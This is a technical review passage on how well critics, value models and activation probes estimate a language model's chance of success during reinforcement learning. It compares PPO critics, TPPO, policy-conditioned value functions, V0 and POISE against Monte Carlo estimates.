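In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of a critic's predictions with V^π, using a 7-billion-parameter model and competition mathematics problems. They estimated V^π at each reasoning step from 256 continuations, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. The critic's prediction was within 0.05 of this estimate at no more than 65% of steps. For most of training, the critic was close to chance at picking the best of five next steps sampled from the same point.

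The critic's explained variance was nevertheless between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest that the critic was well trained. A critic can achieve high explained variance by separating easy questions from hard ones, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that explained variance can also mislead when targets are bootstrapped. It rose almost to 1 while training remained unstable, because the targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates.

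Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, introduced the State Value Estimation Benchmark to test critics more systematically. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, took about 5,000 partial solutions to about 1,000 mathematics problems, and estimated each value from 20 continuations. They then compared a PPO critic with the group average that GRPO would use:

| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
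|---|---|
| Average of 40 attempts at the question | 0.164 |
| Critic on new data, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| Critic on new data, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| Critic on data it had trained on, λ = 0.95 | 0.158 |
| Critic on data it had trained on, λ = 1 | 0.152 |

The critic's estimates were close to the group average, so a separate network the size of the model had learned roughly what GRPO computes by counting successes. Some of each error comes from noise in the reference, which is off by about 0.09 on average when the true success rate is 0.5. But this noise can't explain why the critic's estimates and the group average were so similar.

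The critic's error was 0.013 to 0.021 lower than the group average's with a 3-billion-parameter model and questions from five areas, including science and programming, again on data the critic had trained on. Averaging just two continuations from the partial solution gave a more accurate estimate than the critic in all five areas. Chen and colleagues also built an estimator, Hista, that averages the outcomes of other attempts and gives more weight to those with similar internal activations. Hista was also more accurate than the critic in every area and needed no new continuations, so the existing attempts contained information that the critic had not learned.

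Li and colleagues studied how a critic's estimates change within an answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and evaluated 64 answers at 19 intermediate points, using 128 to 256 continuations per point to estimate the success rate. The success rate often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate hardly moved, a pattern they call Value Flattening. They also found it in a game where an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. When they enlarged the lake without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate.

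Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's estimate rises when a step helps and falls when a step hurts. At five stages of training, they had an 8-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each of 64 problems. They marked nine points in each answer and ran 128 continuations from each point to estimate the success rate there. When the success rate changed between neighbouring points, the PPO critic's estimate moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last.

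The near-chance level is stronger evidence than the decline. The number of pairs with a measured change fell from 2,765 to 1,991, so the stages compare different sets of steps. A result below 50% could arise without the critic having learned anything backwards, if its estimates tended to drift down during an answer while most of the measured changes were upwards.

### Why critics miss the changes

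Lagging behind a changing policy may make the critic's problem worse, but it can't be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues froze the model and found that the critic still stayed close to the group average. Wang and colleagues also trained critics for a frozen model, and a standard critic got the direction right only 50.51% of the time.

Another suspect is the shared outcome label. Every token in an answer has the same Monte Carlo target, the final reward R, even though the tokens have different values. Li and colleagues show that the critic's average loss over an answer of T tokens splits into two parts:

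(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

Here v_t is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average estimate for the answer. The last term is the variance of the estimates within the answer, so the loss penalises estimates that rise and fall.

Suppose a quarter of a model's attempts find a key step and then succeed 80% of the time, while the rest always fail. V^π is 0.2 at the start and 0.8 after the key step. If a single attempt finds the step and is scored once at each point, these correct values have an average squared error of 0.34, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. A constant estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. Over all attempts, however, the correct values have an average squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for a constant 0.2.

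V^π therefore remains the correct target despite the shared label. *Start Classifying* (2026) also makes this point about squared-error training. V^π is hard to estimate, however, because a long partial answer rarely occurs twice. The critic usually has only one outcome for each such state and must infer the value from other answers.

Li and colleagues suggest that neighbouring tokens add to the problem. Their states share almost all of their text, so an answer with thousands of tokens produces nearly the same update many times. They therefore trained the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with an extra point near the end of long answers. After subtracting each answer's average, the critic's squared error at the three points was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than with standard PPO. The trained model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose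 from 37.6% to 45.6%.

Three randomly placed points gave a score of only 36.6%, so using fewer labels is not enough, and their position matters too. This result fits the neighbouring-token explanation better than one based on the variance term alone, because random points also reduce the number of estimates that the variance term covers.

A critic's design may also limit its accuracy. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one frozen model. The larger critics were no more accurate, and results varied widely between random seeds. The researchers argue that some values are too complex to compute in a single pass through a network. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before estimating were more accurate and improved more with size.

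### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Wang and colleagues designed a critic around the way that success probabilities change. Each new token is evidence about whether the answer will succeed, so Bayes' rule gives the next value. The odds of success are V/(1 − V), and their logarithm is written logit V. For a fixed policy and values strictly between 0 and 1,

logit V^π(s_{t+1}) − logit V^π(s_t) = log [ P(a_t | s_t, success) / P(a_t | s_t, failure) ]

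The right-hand side compares how often the model chooses this token in continuations that succeed and in those that fail.

Suppose V^π is 0.2, so the odds of success are 0.25. The model chooses a certain token next in 60% of its successful continuations and 15% of its failed ones. Choosing that token therefore multiplies the odds by 4, to 1, and raises the value to 0.5. Counting gives the same result, since out of 100 continuations, 12 of the 20 successes and 12 of the 80 failures have the token at this point. A later token four times as common in failures as in successes would bring the value back to 0.2.

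The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. Its training data are the same final outcomes, but each output now affects every later estimate in the answer. With the language model frozen, the critics compared as follows:

| Critic and loss | Correct direction, all measured changes | Correct direction, changes above one standard error |
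|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

With the same loss, the new design added two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for TPPO, 51.67% to 53.77%, lies above chance, unlike those for the standard critics. But the critic still gets the direction of change wrong almost half the time, even for the changes measured more reliably. The identity describes the true values and doesn't guarantee that the critic learns the right increments, because any sequence of probabilities between 0 and 1, even a flat one, can be written as such a sum.

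The trained models improved much more than the critic's directional accuracy did. The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9% with TPPO. On competition problems, the new critic's estimates were also closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position tested, so part of the gain may come from a more accurate overall level of the estimates.

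Wang and colleagues also report that R − V had the same sign as its Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO in the later stages. This is weak evidence of better judgement about steps, because when R is 0 or 1, every estimate strictly between 0 and 1 gives R − V the same sign. The sign can differ if a standard critic's estimate falls outside that range, or if all 128 continuations end like the original answer, which makes the reference exactly zero. References of zero were probably more common for the PPO model. At the last stage, 51% of its neighbouring points showed no change in success rate, compared with 32% for the TPPO model, a difference almost as large as the reported gain.

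### From the target to the estimate

Small choices in the training procedure can change what the critic learns to predict. Some systems discard answers that reach the length limit before finishing. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the objective then becomes the reward among completed answers. If a model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are correct, its success rate is 0.3, but a critic trained only on the finished answers learns 0.5. The paper recommends keeping the unfinished answers in the critic's data.

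Better training can also make a critic more useful. Qi and colleagues restricted the critic's estimates to the possible range of rewards, trained it on final outcomes and stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch. Their method generated one answer per question and matched or exceeded a group-based method that generated 16 per question, with the same total number of answers. They could also show the critic the reference answer, which the language model never received. Even then, the critic was trained to estimate the language model's chance of success.

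A critic may be useful for training even if it rarely identifies the decisive step. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found, across more than 1,200 training runs, that PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches. In mathematics, PPO's lead disappeared at batches of 256 to 1,024 answers, depending on how much it bootstrapped. We would expect this if the critic mainly reduces noise, since larger batches also reduce it. Even a rough estimate of the model's success rate on each question can provide much of that noise reduction.

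If a model solves a question 40% of the time, an estimate of 0.4 is correct before the model starts writing but badly wrong after an error that leaves a 1% chance of recovery. As training continued in Li and colleagues' experiment, the standard critic's average estimate for an answer became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, while its estimates varied less within each answer. The critic could achieve the first improvement by learning which questions the model usually solves, without being able to recognise a failing attempt. It is trained to predict the model's own success, but only a test against fresh continuations from the same point can show whether its estimates are accurate there. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) therefore tries estimating success from the activations of the model that is writing the answer.

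## Value models that take the policy as an input

A language model's critic receives only the text so far, and the CoinRun critic receives only an image, so neither has any information about the agent beyond what the state happens to reveal. The policy affects such a critic only through its training data, so if the agent changes, the critic's output for a given state stays the same until someone retrains it. Some researchers have instead given the value function a description of the policy as a second input.

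### One function for many policies

For the simplified cliff walk, where a fall ends the attempt, such a function is easy to write down. A walker that takes the ten-step edge route and explores at rate ε arrives with probability

V(ε) = (1 − ε/4)¹⁰

The formula gives 0.78 for an exploration rate of 10%, 0.88 for 5% and 1 for no exploration. Unlike the walker's value table, it needs no retraining when the programmer turns exploration off.

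In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) point out that every task has a function from policies to expected returns, because the policy and the environment together determine the expected return. Computing this function exactly requires the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, which an agent rarely knows, so they train a network to approximate it from examples of policies and their returns.

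Labelling each result in the replay data with the policy that produced it also keeps the critic from averaging over different policies. If one policy succeeds 20% of the time and another 80%, a critic that takes the policy as an input can learn both values instead of their average.

### The policy's weights as input

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a policy by θ, the list of all the weights in its network. It defines three functions: V(θ) is the expected return from the start of an episode, V(s, θ) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a, θ) is the expected return from state s when the first action is a.

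Each training example for V(θ) comes from slightly changing the current policy's weights at random and running the changed policy for one episode. The changed weights θ are stored with the return R, and the value network is adjusted to reduce (R − V(θ))² over the stored pairs. V(s, θ) can instead learn from single steps by bootstrapping, with the target R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}, θ). The estimate and the target use the same θ, so both refer to the same policy.

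A trained V(θ) can also improve a policy without running it, by changing θ in the direction that raises the predicted return. Faccio and colleagues tested this on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. They froze V(θ) after 100,000 time steps and used it to train five new policies from random weights. These policies averaged a return of 297, while the best policy in V's training data had reached 225. In another test, V(s, θ) learned from a fixed set of 100,000 steps, in which the policy changed every 200 steps. New policies trained with it reached 237, compared with 58 for the best policy in the data, but later fell to 167.

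These returns show that the value functions could guide policies they had not been trained on, but not that their predictions were accurate. The later fall may have a similar cause to maximisation bias in Q-learning. Searching for the policy weights with the highest predicted return tends to find weights whose return the function overestimates.

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured the prediction error directly in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*. They generated 20,000 small random policies for a simple movement task, trained a value function on some of them and tested it on the rest. The average loss was 1.782 for the training policies and 2.071 for the unseen ones, a 16% increase.

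They also trained two critics while a PPO agent learned to balance a pole. One was an ordinary critic, and the other also took the policy's weights as input. After each policy update, they measured both critics' errors before either had trained on the new policy's data. The critic that received the weights almost always had the lower error.

For example, suppose a policy update raises a state's true value from 0.50 to 0.70. An ordinary critic that had learned 0.53 is now 0.17 too low. A critic that also takes the policy as an input might estimate 0.53 for the old policy and 0.62 for the new one, which is only 0.08 too low. Tang and colleagues prove that such a critic's new estimate is at least as close to the new true value as its old estimate if its errors for the two policies add up to no more than the change in true value. Here the condition holds because the errors add up to 0.11 and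 the change is 0.20.

Raw weights work less well for larger policies. When Tang and colleagues trained agents with thousands of weights, PPO scored 1,505 on a simulated walking task, but only 317 when its critic also received the raw weights. They then trained another network to compress the weights into a description of 64 numbers, with similar descriptions for similar policies. When the critic received this description instead, the agent scored 2,038. Their best versions improved on PPO by about 40% in most tasks. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that this method keeps PPO's usual policy update and uses the description only to estimate values, so the gain probably comes from better estimates.

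### Describing a policy by its actions

Raw weights are a difficult input partly because many different settings produce the same behaviour, as *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) explains. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights θ but not the policy. A value function that takes θ as input has to learn that both versions have the same value.

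Harb and colleagues avoid this by describing each policy by its actions in the same set of probing states. The value network receives only these actions. Training adjusts both the network's weights and the probing states, to find states in which the actions best predict the return. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) compare this to a teacher who learns both which questions to ask students and how to score the answers.

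The policy description contains no weights, so it also works for policies with a different architecture. In Swimmer, Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues trained a value function on neural-network policies, then used it to train a much simpler linear policy. The linear policy achieved a return of 345, close to the 360 of the best network in the training data.

In a simple task, a few probing states can be enough to characterize a policy. The researchers recorded a near-optimal Swimmer policy's actions in three learned probing states and trained a new policy to reproduce only those actions. The new policy got a return of 355, compared with the original's 364. A walking robot needed at least 50 probing states to reach a return above 2,000. Any two policies that choose the same actions in the probing states receive the same value estimate, even if one fails badly in other states.

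Describing a policy by its actions doesn't always work better than describing it by its weights. In *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot with up to 4,096 copies of the environment running in parallel. Giving the value function the policy's raw weights led to better policies than giving it the policy's actions in 200 probing states, and the results were competitive with PPO. But they trained the value function only on fresh data from slightly altered copies of the current policy, and kept all the policy's weights within a narrow range. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one function can evaluate very different policies from their weights.

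### V₀: describing a language model by its record

A language model has far too many weights to use as an input in this way. Its critic receives text that the model wrote, which might reveal how capable the model is, but *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it doesn't. Two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, had to find the smallest value of |z − 1 − i| for complex numbers z such that z − 4/z is purely imaginary. Both correctly worked out, in nearly identical steps, that z lies on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then found the shortest distance geometrically, while the smaller one switched to trigonometry and made mistakes.

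At the point where they diverged, V^π was probably much higher for the larger model, but a critic that received only the text could not tell the models apart. This matters only for a critic that has to cover several models or successive versions of one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a model by its record, a list C of past questions, each marked 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. Their value model, V₀, takes C and a new question x and estimates the probability that the model with that record will answer x correctly. The subscript refers to state zero, the question before any of the answer has been written.

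V₀ processes the record in three stages. First, an existing language model with 0.6 billion parameters converts each question into a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. An adapter then uses attention to extract 168 features of six numbers each from the vector, using 168 learned queries that it adjusts slightly for each question. This produces a table with one row per question, where each column represents the same kind of feature in every row.

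The last stage is TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables. It receives the rows for 256 past questions with their outcomes, plus the row for the new question, and outputs the probability of success. Zhang and colleagues trained only the adapter. When the language model changes, V₀ needs new results as input but no retraining.

The training data came from three language models learning mathematics with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues saved about 247 versions, or checkpoints, of each model and estimated each checkpoint's success rate on a question from its ten attempts at that question.

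### A shortcut that ignores the question

V₀'s main loss is cross-entropy, as it is for KataGo's value head. Zhang and colleagues prove that a value model can reduce this loss by learning only how strong each agent is in general. Suppose half the data come from an agent that solves 80% of questions and half from one that solves 20%. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Predicting 0.8 for the first agent and 0.2 for the second, whatever the question, lowers the loss to 0.50.

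In terms of information, the outcome Y depends on the question X and the record C as follows:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

The shortcut uses only the first term on the right, which is the information about the outcome contained in the record alone. The second term is the information the question adds once the record is known.

To counter it, Zhang and colleagues added a ranking loss. They pair a question x⁺ that an agent solved with a question x⁻ that the same agent failed, using the same record for both:

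L_rank = −log σ( s(x⁺, C) − s(x⁻, C) )

Here s is V₀'s score before σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to a probability. A model can lower its ranking loss only by distinguishing the questions. If it ignores the question, it gives both the same score and the loss stays at 0.69, however well it estimates the agent's general strength.

The ranking loss alone can't produce correct probabilities because it depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 1 and −1 give the same loss as scores of 3 and 1, although the first pair corresponds to success rates of 0.73 and 0.27 and the second to 0.95 and 0.73. V₀ therefore trains on 0.25 × L_rank + 0.75 × L_CE, where L_CE is the cross-entropy.

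Zhang and colleagues measure the two kinds of knowledge separately. The AUC within one checkpoint is the chance that V₀ scores a question the checkpoint usually solves above one it usually fails. A model that uses only the shortcut gets 0.5. Pairwise accuracy is how often, for two checkpoints on the same question, the one that did better gets the higher estimate. A model that ignores the agent does no better than chance on pairwise accuracy, but a model that uses only the shortcut can do well.

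| Training loss | AUC within a checkpoint | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.686 | 0.783 |
| Ranking only | 0.578 | 0.611 |
| Both | 0.705 | 0.839 |

The model's AUC was already well above 0.5 with cross-entropy alone, so its predictions depended on the question. The ranking loss raised the AUC by only 0.019. The proof shows that the shortcut lowers the loss, but not that training will converge to it.

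V₀'s performance also depends on the length of the record. When the record grew from 32 past questions to 512, the AUC rose from 0.538 to 0.733 and pairwise accuracy rose from 0.765 to 0.856. V₀ could compare the strength of two checkpoints from a short record, but it needed a much longer one to predict which questions a checkpoint would solve.

### V₀ against an ordinary value model

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary value model for each of the three language models. Each value model had the same architecture as its language model, with an output for the estimated value, and they kept retraining it as the language model changed. The table shows the AUC within a checkpoint, first for V₀ and then for the ordinary value model. An epoch is one pass through the training questions. The last column comes from a separate test on questions that neither value model had trained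 on.

| Language model | First epoch | All epochs | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.887 / 0.708 | 0.913 / 0.840 | 0.710 / 0.560 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.893 / 0.731 | 0.904 / 0.898 | 0.689 / 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.883 / 0.637 | 0.879 / 0.830 | 0.693 / 0.527 |

V₀'s lead was 0.16 to 0.25 in the first epoch, but only 0.01 to 0.07 over all epochs. This is probably partly because the questions repeat, so the ordinary model could learn which ones the language model usually solves. Reusing each question's success rate from the previous epoch as the prediction gave an AUC of 0.728 to 0.860.

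V₀ probably benefited from familiar questions too. In the main comparison, its training data could include test questions answered by earlier checkpoints, and its AUC fell to about 0.7 when the questions were new. Its mean squared error on new questions was 0.138 to 0.165, or a typical error of about 0.4 in the estimated success rate. The ordinary model's mean squared error was 0.267 to 0.583. Always predicting 0.5 would give at most 0.25, so the ordinary model was a weak baseline on these questions.

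Pairwise accuracy on new questions is more informative about whose competence V₀ estimates. The state stays the same and only the agent changes, so the CoinRun critic could not pass this kind of test without retraining. V₀'s estimates changed in the right direction most of the time, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for the ordinary model.

*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to V₀, uses the agent's actual results to correct V₀'s estimates, which can be badly wrong for unfamiliar questions. The language model answers each question four times, and the method keeps V₀'s estimate unless the results differ from it by more than chance would easily explain. If V₀ predicts 0.5 and three of the four answers are correct, the estimate stays at 0.5. If all four are correct, it rises to 0.875, and the method can request more answers, up to 16 in total.

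Even without the extra answers, training with four or eight answers per question produced better models than GRPO with 16, at the same total number of answers per step. Training failed with only one or two answers per question. V₀'s estimate was therefore a useful starting point, but it could not replace the agent's own results.

### A model that can rate any agent

V₀ estimates the success of the model whose record it is given, provided that the record is current. Given another model's record, the same network estimates that model's chances instead. In the original V₀ paper, Zhang and colleagues use this to choose among 11 language models, by comparing estimates that combine each model's cost with its chance of success on a question.

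But V₀ is separate from all of these models, and it estimates a language model's competence from that model's past results.

An outside model may predict a model's success as well as the model itself can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. When the predictors also saw the answers they were judging, Qwen was more accurate than Llama on both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

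Xiao and colleagues also trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight language models. On average, it was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than predictors each trained on one model's record, so the other models' records helped to predict a particular model's success. An accurate, explicit estimate of an agent's competence can come entirely from outside the agent. Taking the policy as an input therefore isn't enough to make the estimate the agent's own. That also depends on how the agent produces and uses the estimate.

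## Reading a language model's own chance of success from its activations

V₀ estimates a language model's chance of success from a record of past results. Other researchers have tried to predict success from the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network outputs at every token. They train a probe, often just a weighted sum of these numbers, to make the prediction. If the probe works before the model has written any of its answer, the activations already contain information about the outcome. But that information could be about the model's own chance of success, or only about how hard the question is for solvers in general.

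### Hard for whom?

V* is 1 for easy and hard questions alike, so it can't express how hard a question is. A difficulty rating instead describes how a particular group of solvers performs. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, estimates such ratings from test results. In its simplest form, a student with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

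P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This probability is V^π for the student, so human difficulty reflects the question's value under other people's policies.

Suppose students solve question A 80% of the time and question B 20% of the time, while a language model solves A 40% of the time and B 95% of the time. A probe for human difficulty should rank A as easier, and a probe for the model's own success should rank B as easier. The two rankings probably agree on most questions, so a probe's high score alone doesn't show which quantity it measures.

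### Students' results and the model's own

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared human difficulty with models' own success rates on about 4,000 problems from a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Each problem has an IRT difficulty rating based on many students' results. To measure a model's success rate, the researchers had it answer each problem repeatedly and took the share of correct answers, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π at the question. They used 50 attempts per problem for two small Qwen mathematics models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

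The probes used activations from the last few tokens of the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each target and each model or effort level, using 800 problems for training and validation and 2,975 for testing. For comparison, they made predictions from the words in the question alone. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the predictions put the problems in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are unrelated to it.

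| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words | Own success: probe | Own success: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted difficulty for humans much better than they predicted the models' own success. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's own success also fell as the model reasoned longer. The researchers conclude that the activations represent difficulty for humans robustly and carry a more fragile signal of the model's own success.

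Noise in the measured success rates may explain part of the fall. A success rate measured over five attempts has only six possible values. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even perfect predictions of them would have a Pearson correlation of only 0.85 with the measured rates. If they were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the limit would be 0.40. GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer over five attempts was correct on 60% of the problems at low effort and 84% at high effort, so its success rates were probably bunched closer to 1 at high effort.

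The predictions from words alone fell too. The probe's lead over them was 0.16 at low effort, 0.19 at medium and 0.15 at high, so the activations kept most of their advantage over the wording. The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 is therefore only weak evidence that a long chain of reasoning is harder to predict from its starting point, though that remains plausible.

Noise is a much less likely explanation for the Qwen models' results. With 50 attempts and evenly spread success rates, the limit would be 0.98, but the probes reached only 0.64. These models' activations seem to predict difficulty for students better than they predict the models' own success.

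Lugoloobi and colleagues nevertheless found that the own-success probe was better than the students' difficulty ratings at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer would get wrong. This was true at every level of effort. A probe that had learned only an imperfect copy of human difficulty would normally have predicted these failures less well than the ratings themselves. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as effort increased.

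The two findings are compatible. The activations contain a strong signal of human difficulty and a weaker signal that fits the model's results better. But the second signal need not be specific to one model, because language models may share weaknesses that students don't have, for example on problems that depend on a missing diagram. Testing this would require a probe trained on a different model's activations, in a comparison like the one Xiao and colleagues made between Llama and Qwen as predictors of Llama's answers.

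### A probe in place of the critic

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* uses a probe to provide the baseline in reinforcement learning. The method, POISE, has the model write two answers to each question. For each answer, the probe, a linear regression, predicts a success rate from two kinds of input. The first is activations from one layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the question and of the reasoning. The second is three measures of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens.

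The probe reads activations from one answer and is trained to predict the reward of the other. If the model solves a question 30% of the time and the first answer happens to be correct, a probe trained on each answer's own reward could learn to detect that the answer is correct and predict a value near 1. Once the question is fixed, the second answer's reward doesn't depend on the first answer, so the best prediction of it is 0.3. The probe therefore estimates V^π at the question, even though its inputs come from a finished answer.

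POISE makes the same swap when it trains the language model, subtracting from each answer's reward the prediction based on the other answer. A baseline that depended on the answer being scored would bias the update. In an experiment on mathematics, the full method averaged 50.1% on seven benchmarks, while a version that based the prediction on the same answer averaged 40.7%.

POISE refits the probe to recent answers at every step. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 within the first 100 steps. Every 40 steps, the researchers compared the probe's predictions with the average reward of eight new answers per question, and the error stayed stable throughout training. This is good evidence that the estimate followed the current policy, because without refitting, a probe whose inputs had stayed the same would have ended up about 0.2 too low on average.

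The researchers also compared the probe with separately trained critics, using four language models and five datasets. Most critics were full copies of the language model, trained on the same 4,096 examples as the probe. The probe had a lower average error in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and a higher correlation with the measured success rates in 18. For Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, the probe had an error of 0.14, compared with 0.26 for the critic, and a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.68.

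This comparison favours the probe, because the critic received only the question while the probe also received information from an attempt. In a similar test on Qwen3-4B, different inputs gave these results:

| Probe input | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the question | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Uncertainty about the next tokens | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Activations from the reasoning | 0.132 | 0.821 |

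When the probe used activations from the question alone, its correlation was below the critic's 0.68, although its error was slightly lower. Most of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from access to an attempt. The small training set may also have favored the probe, since a linear regression usually needs fewer examples than a large network.

As a training method, POISE did slightly better than PPO with a critic that also received the partial answer. On Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks and PPO averaged 57.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the averages were 49.9% and 49.3%. Unlike PPO, POISE doesn't require training a second large model.

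### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a very small share of a model's activations is enough to predict its chance of success. They call these activations value neurons, by analogy with brain cells whose activity reflects the value of a situation. Finding such a small set helps show where in the network the information is, which a probe that uses thousands of activations doesn't do.

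Their motivation begins with a formula about optimal values. It applies to an idealised agent that maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus with weight τ:

log π*(a|s) = [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / τ

An optimal policy's probabilities therefore give only the difference between Q* and V*. With τ = 1, an agent picks the better of two actions 73% of the time whether they are worth 1 and 0 or 5 and 4. Language models aren't optimal, and even for an optimal agent the formula wouldn't recover V* from the policy alone.

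Xu and colleagues offer the formula as an intuition, then look for the current-policy value. They train a small two-layer network on one layer's activations, using temporal-difference learning on the model's own answers. The final reward is 1 or 0 and there is almost no discounting, so the target is the model's chance of success. Without an entropy bonus, V* couldn't distinguish questions the model solves from those it fails.

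To find the value neurons, the researchers removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. Predictions made just before the answer began were about as accurate with only 1% of the inputs left. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The figures for value neurons use the best pruning level, so they are probably somewhat too high.

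The most striking result comes from an intervention. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model on 500 mathematics problems. They repeated this for each of four early layers and compared it with zeroing other activations:

| Activations set to zero (1% of one layer) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
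| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Chosen by the size of their weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

Accuracy without the value neurons ranged from 37.0% in one layer to 1.2% in another. The controls show that removing 1% of a layer is usually harmless and that the probe had found unusually important activations. They don't show that these activations are important because they represent value, since the model could need them for some other reason.

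Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons in one layer and compared different tasks to test whether the effect was specific to reward. Accuracy fell by 38 and 40 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and by 16 on science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. They suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

Answer length could produce the same pattern. If the damage caused a fatal error at one token in 500, an answer of 400 tokens would avoid such an error only 45% of the time, while an answer of five tokens would avoid it 99% of the time. Mathematical reasoning usually takes far more tokens than recalling a fact, so general damage would hurt it more. Comparing reasoning and recall tasks with equally long answers could test this explanation.

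The researchers describe the interventions as preliminary, not as conclusive causal evidence. They name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, which would make zeroing them especially disruptive. In one layer, they also zeroed the parts of the network selected by four established methods for finding unusually influential ones. This lowered the score on the mathematics problems by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons, so unusual size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results. The researchers still write in their conclusion that the experiments "confirm" a specific tie to reward, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

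### Failing tasks and failing attempts

A probe, like a PPO critic, may tell easy questions from hard ones without recognising when an attempt is failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separated these two abilities using repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task.

In one of their examples, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The failure has the higher risk in 81 pairs, the risks are equal in 18, and the success has the higher risk in one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Within either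 task it is 0.5, because all attempts have the same predicted risk.

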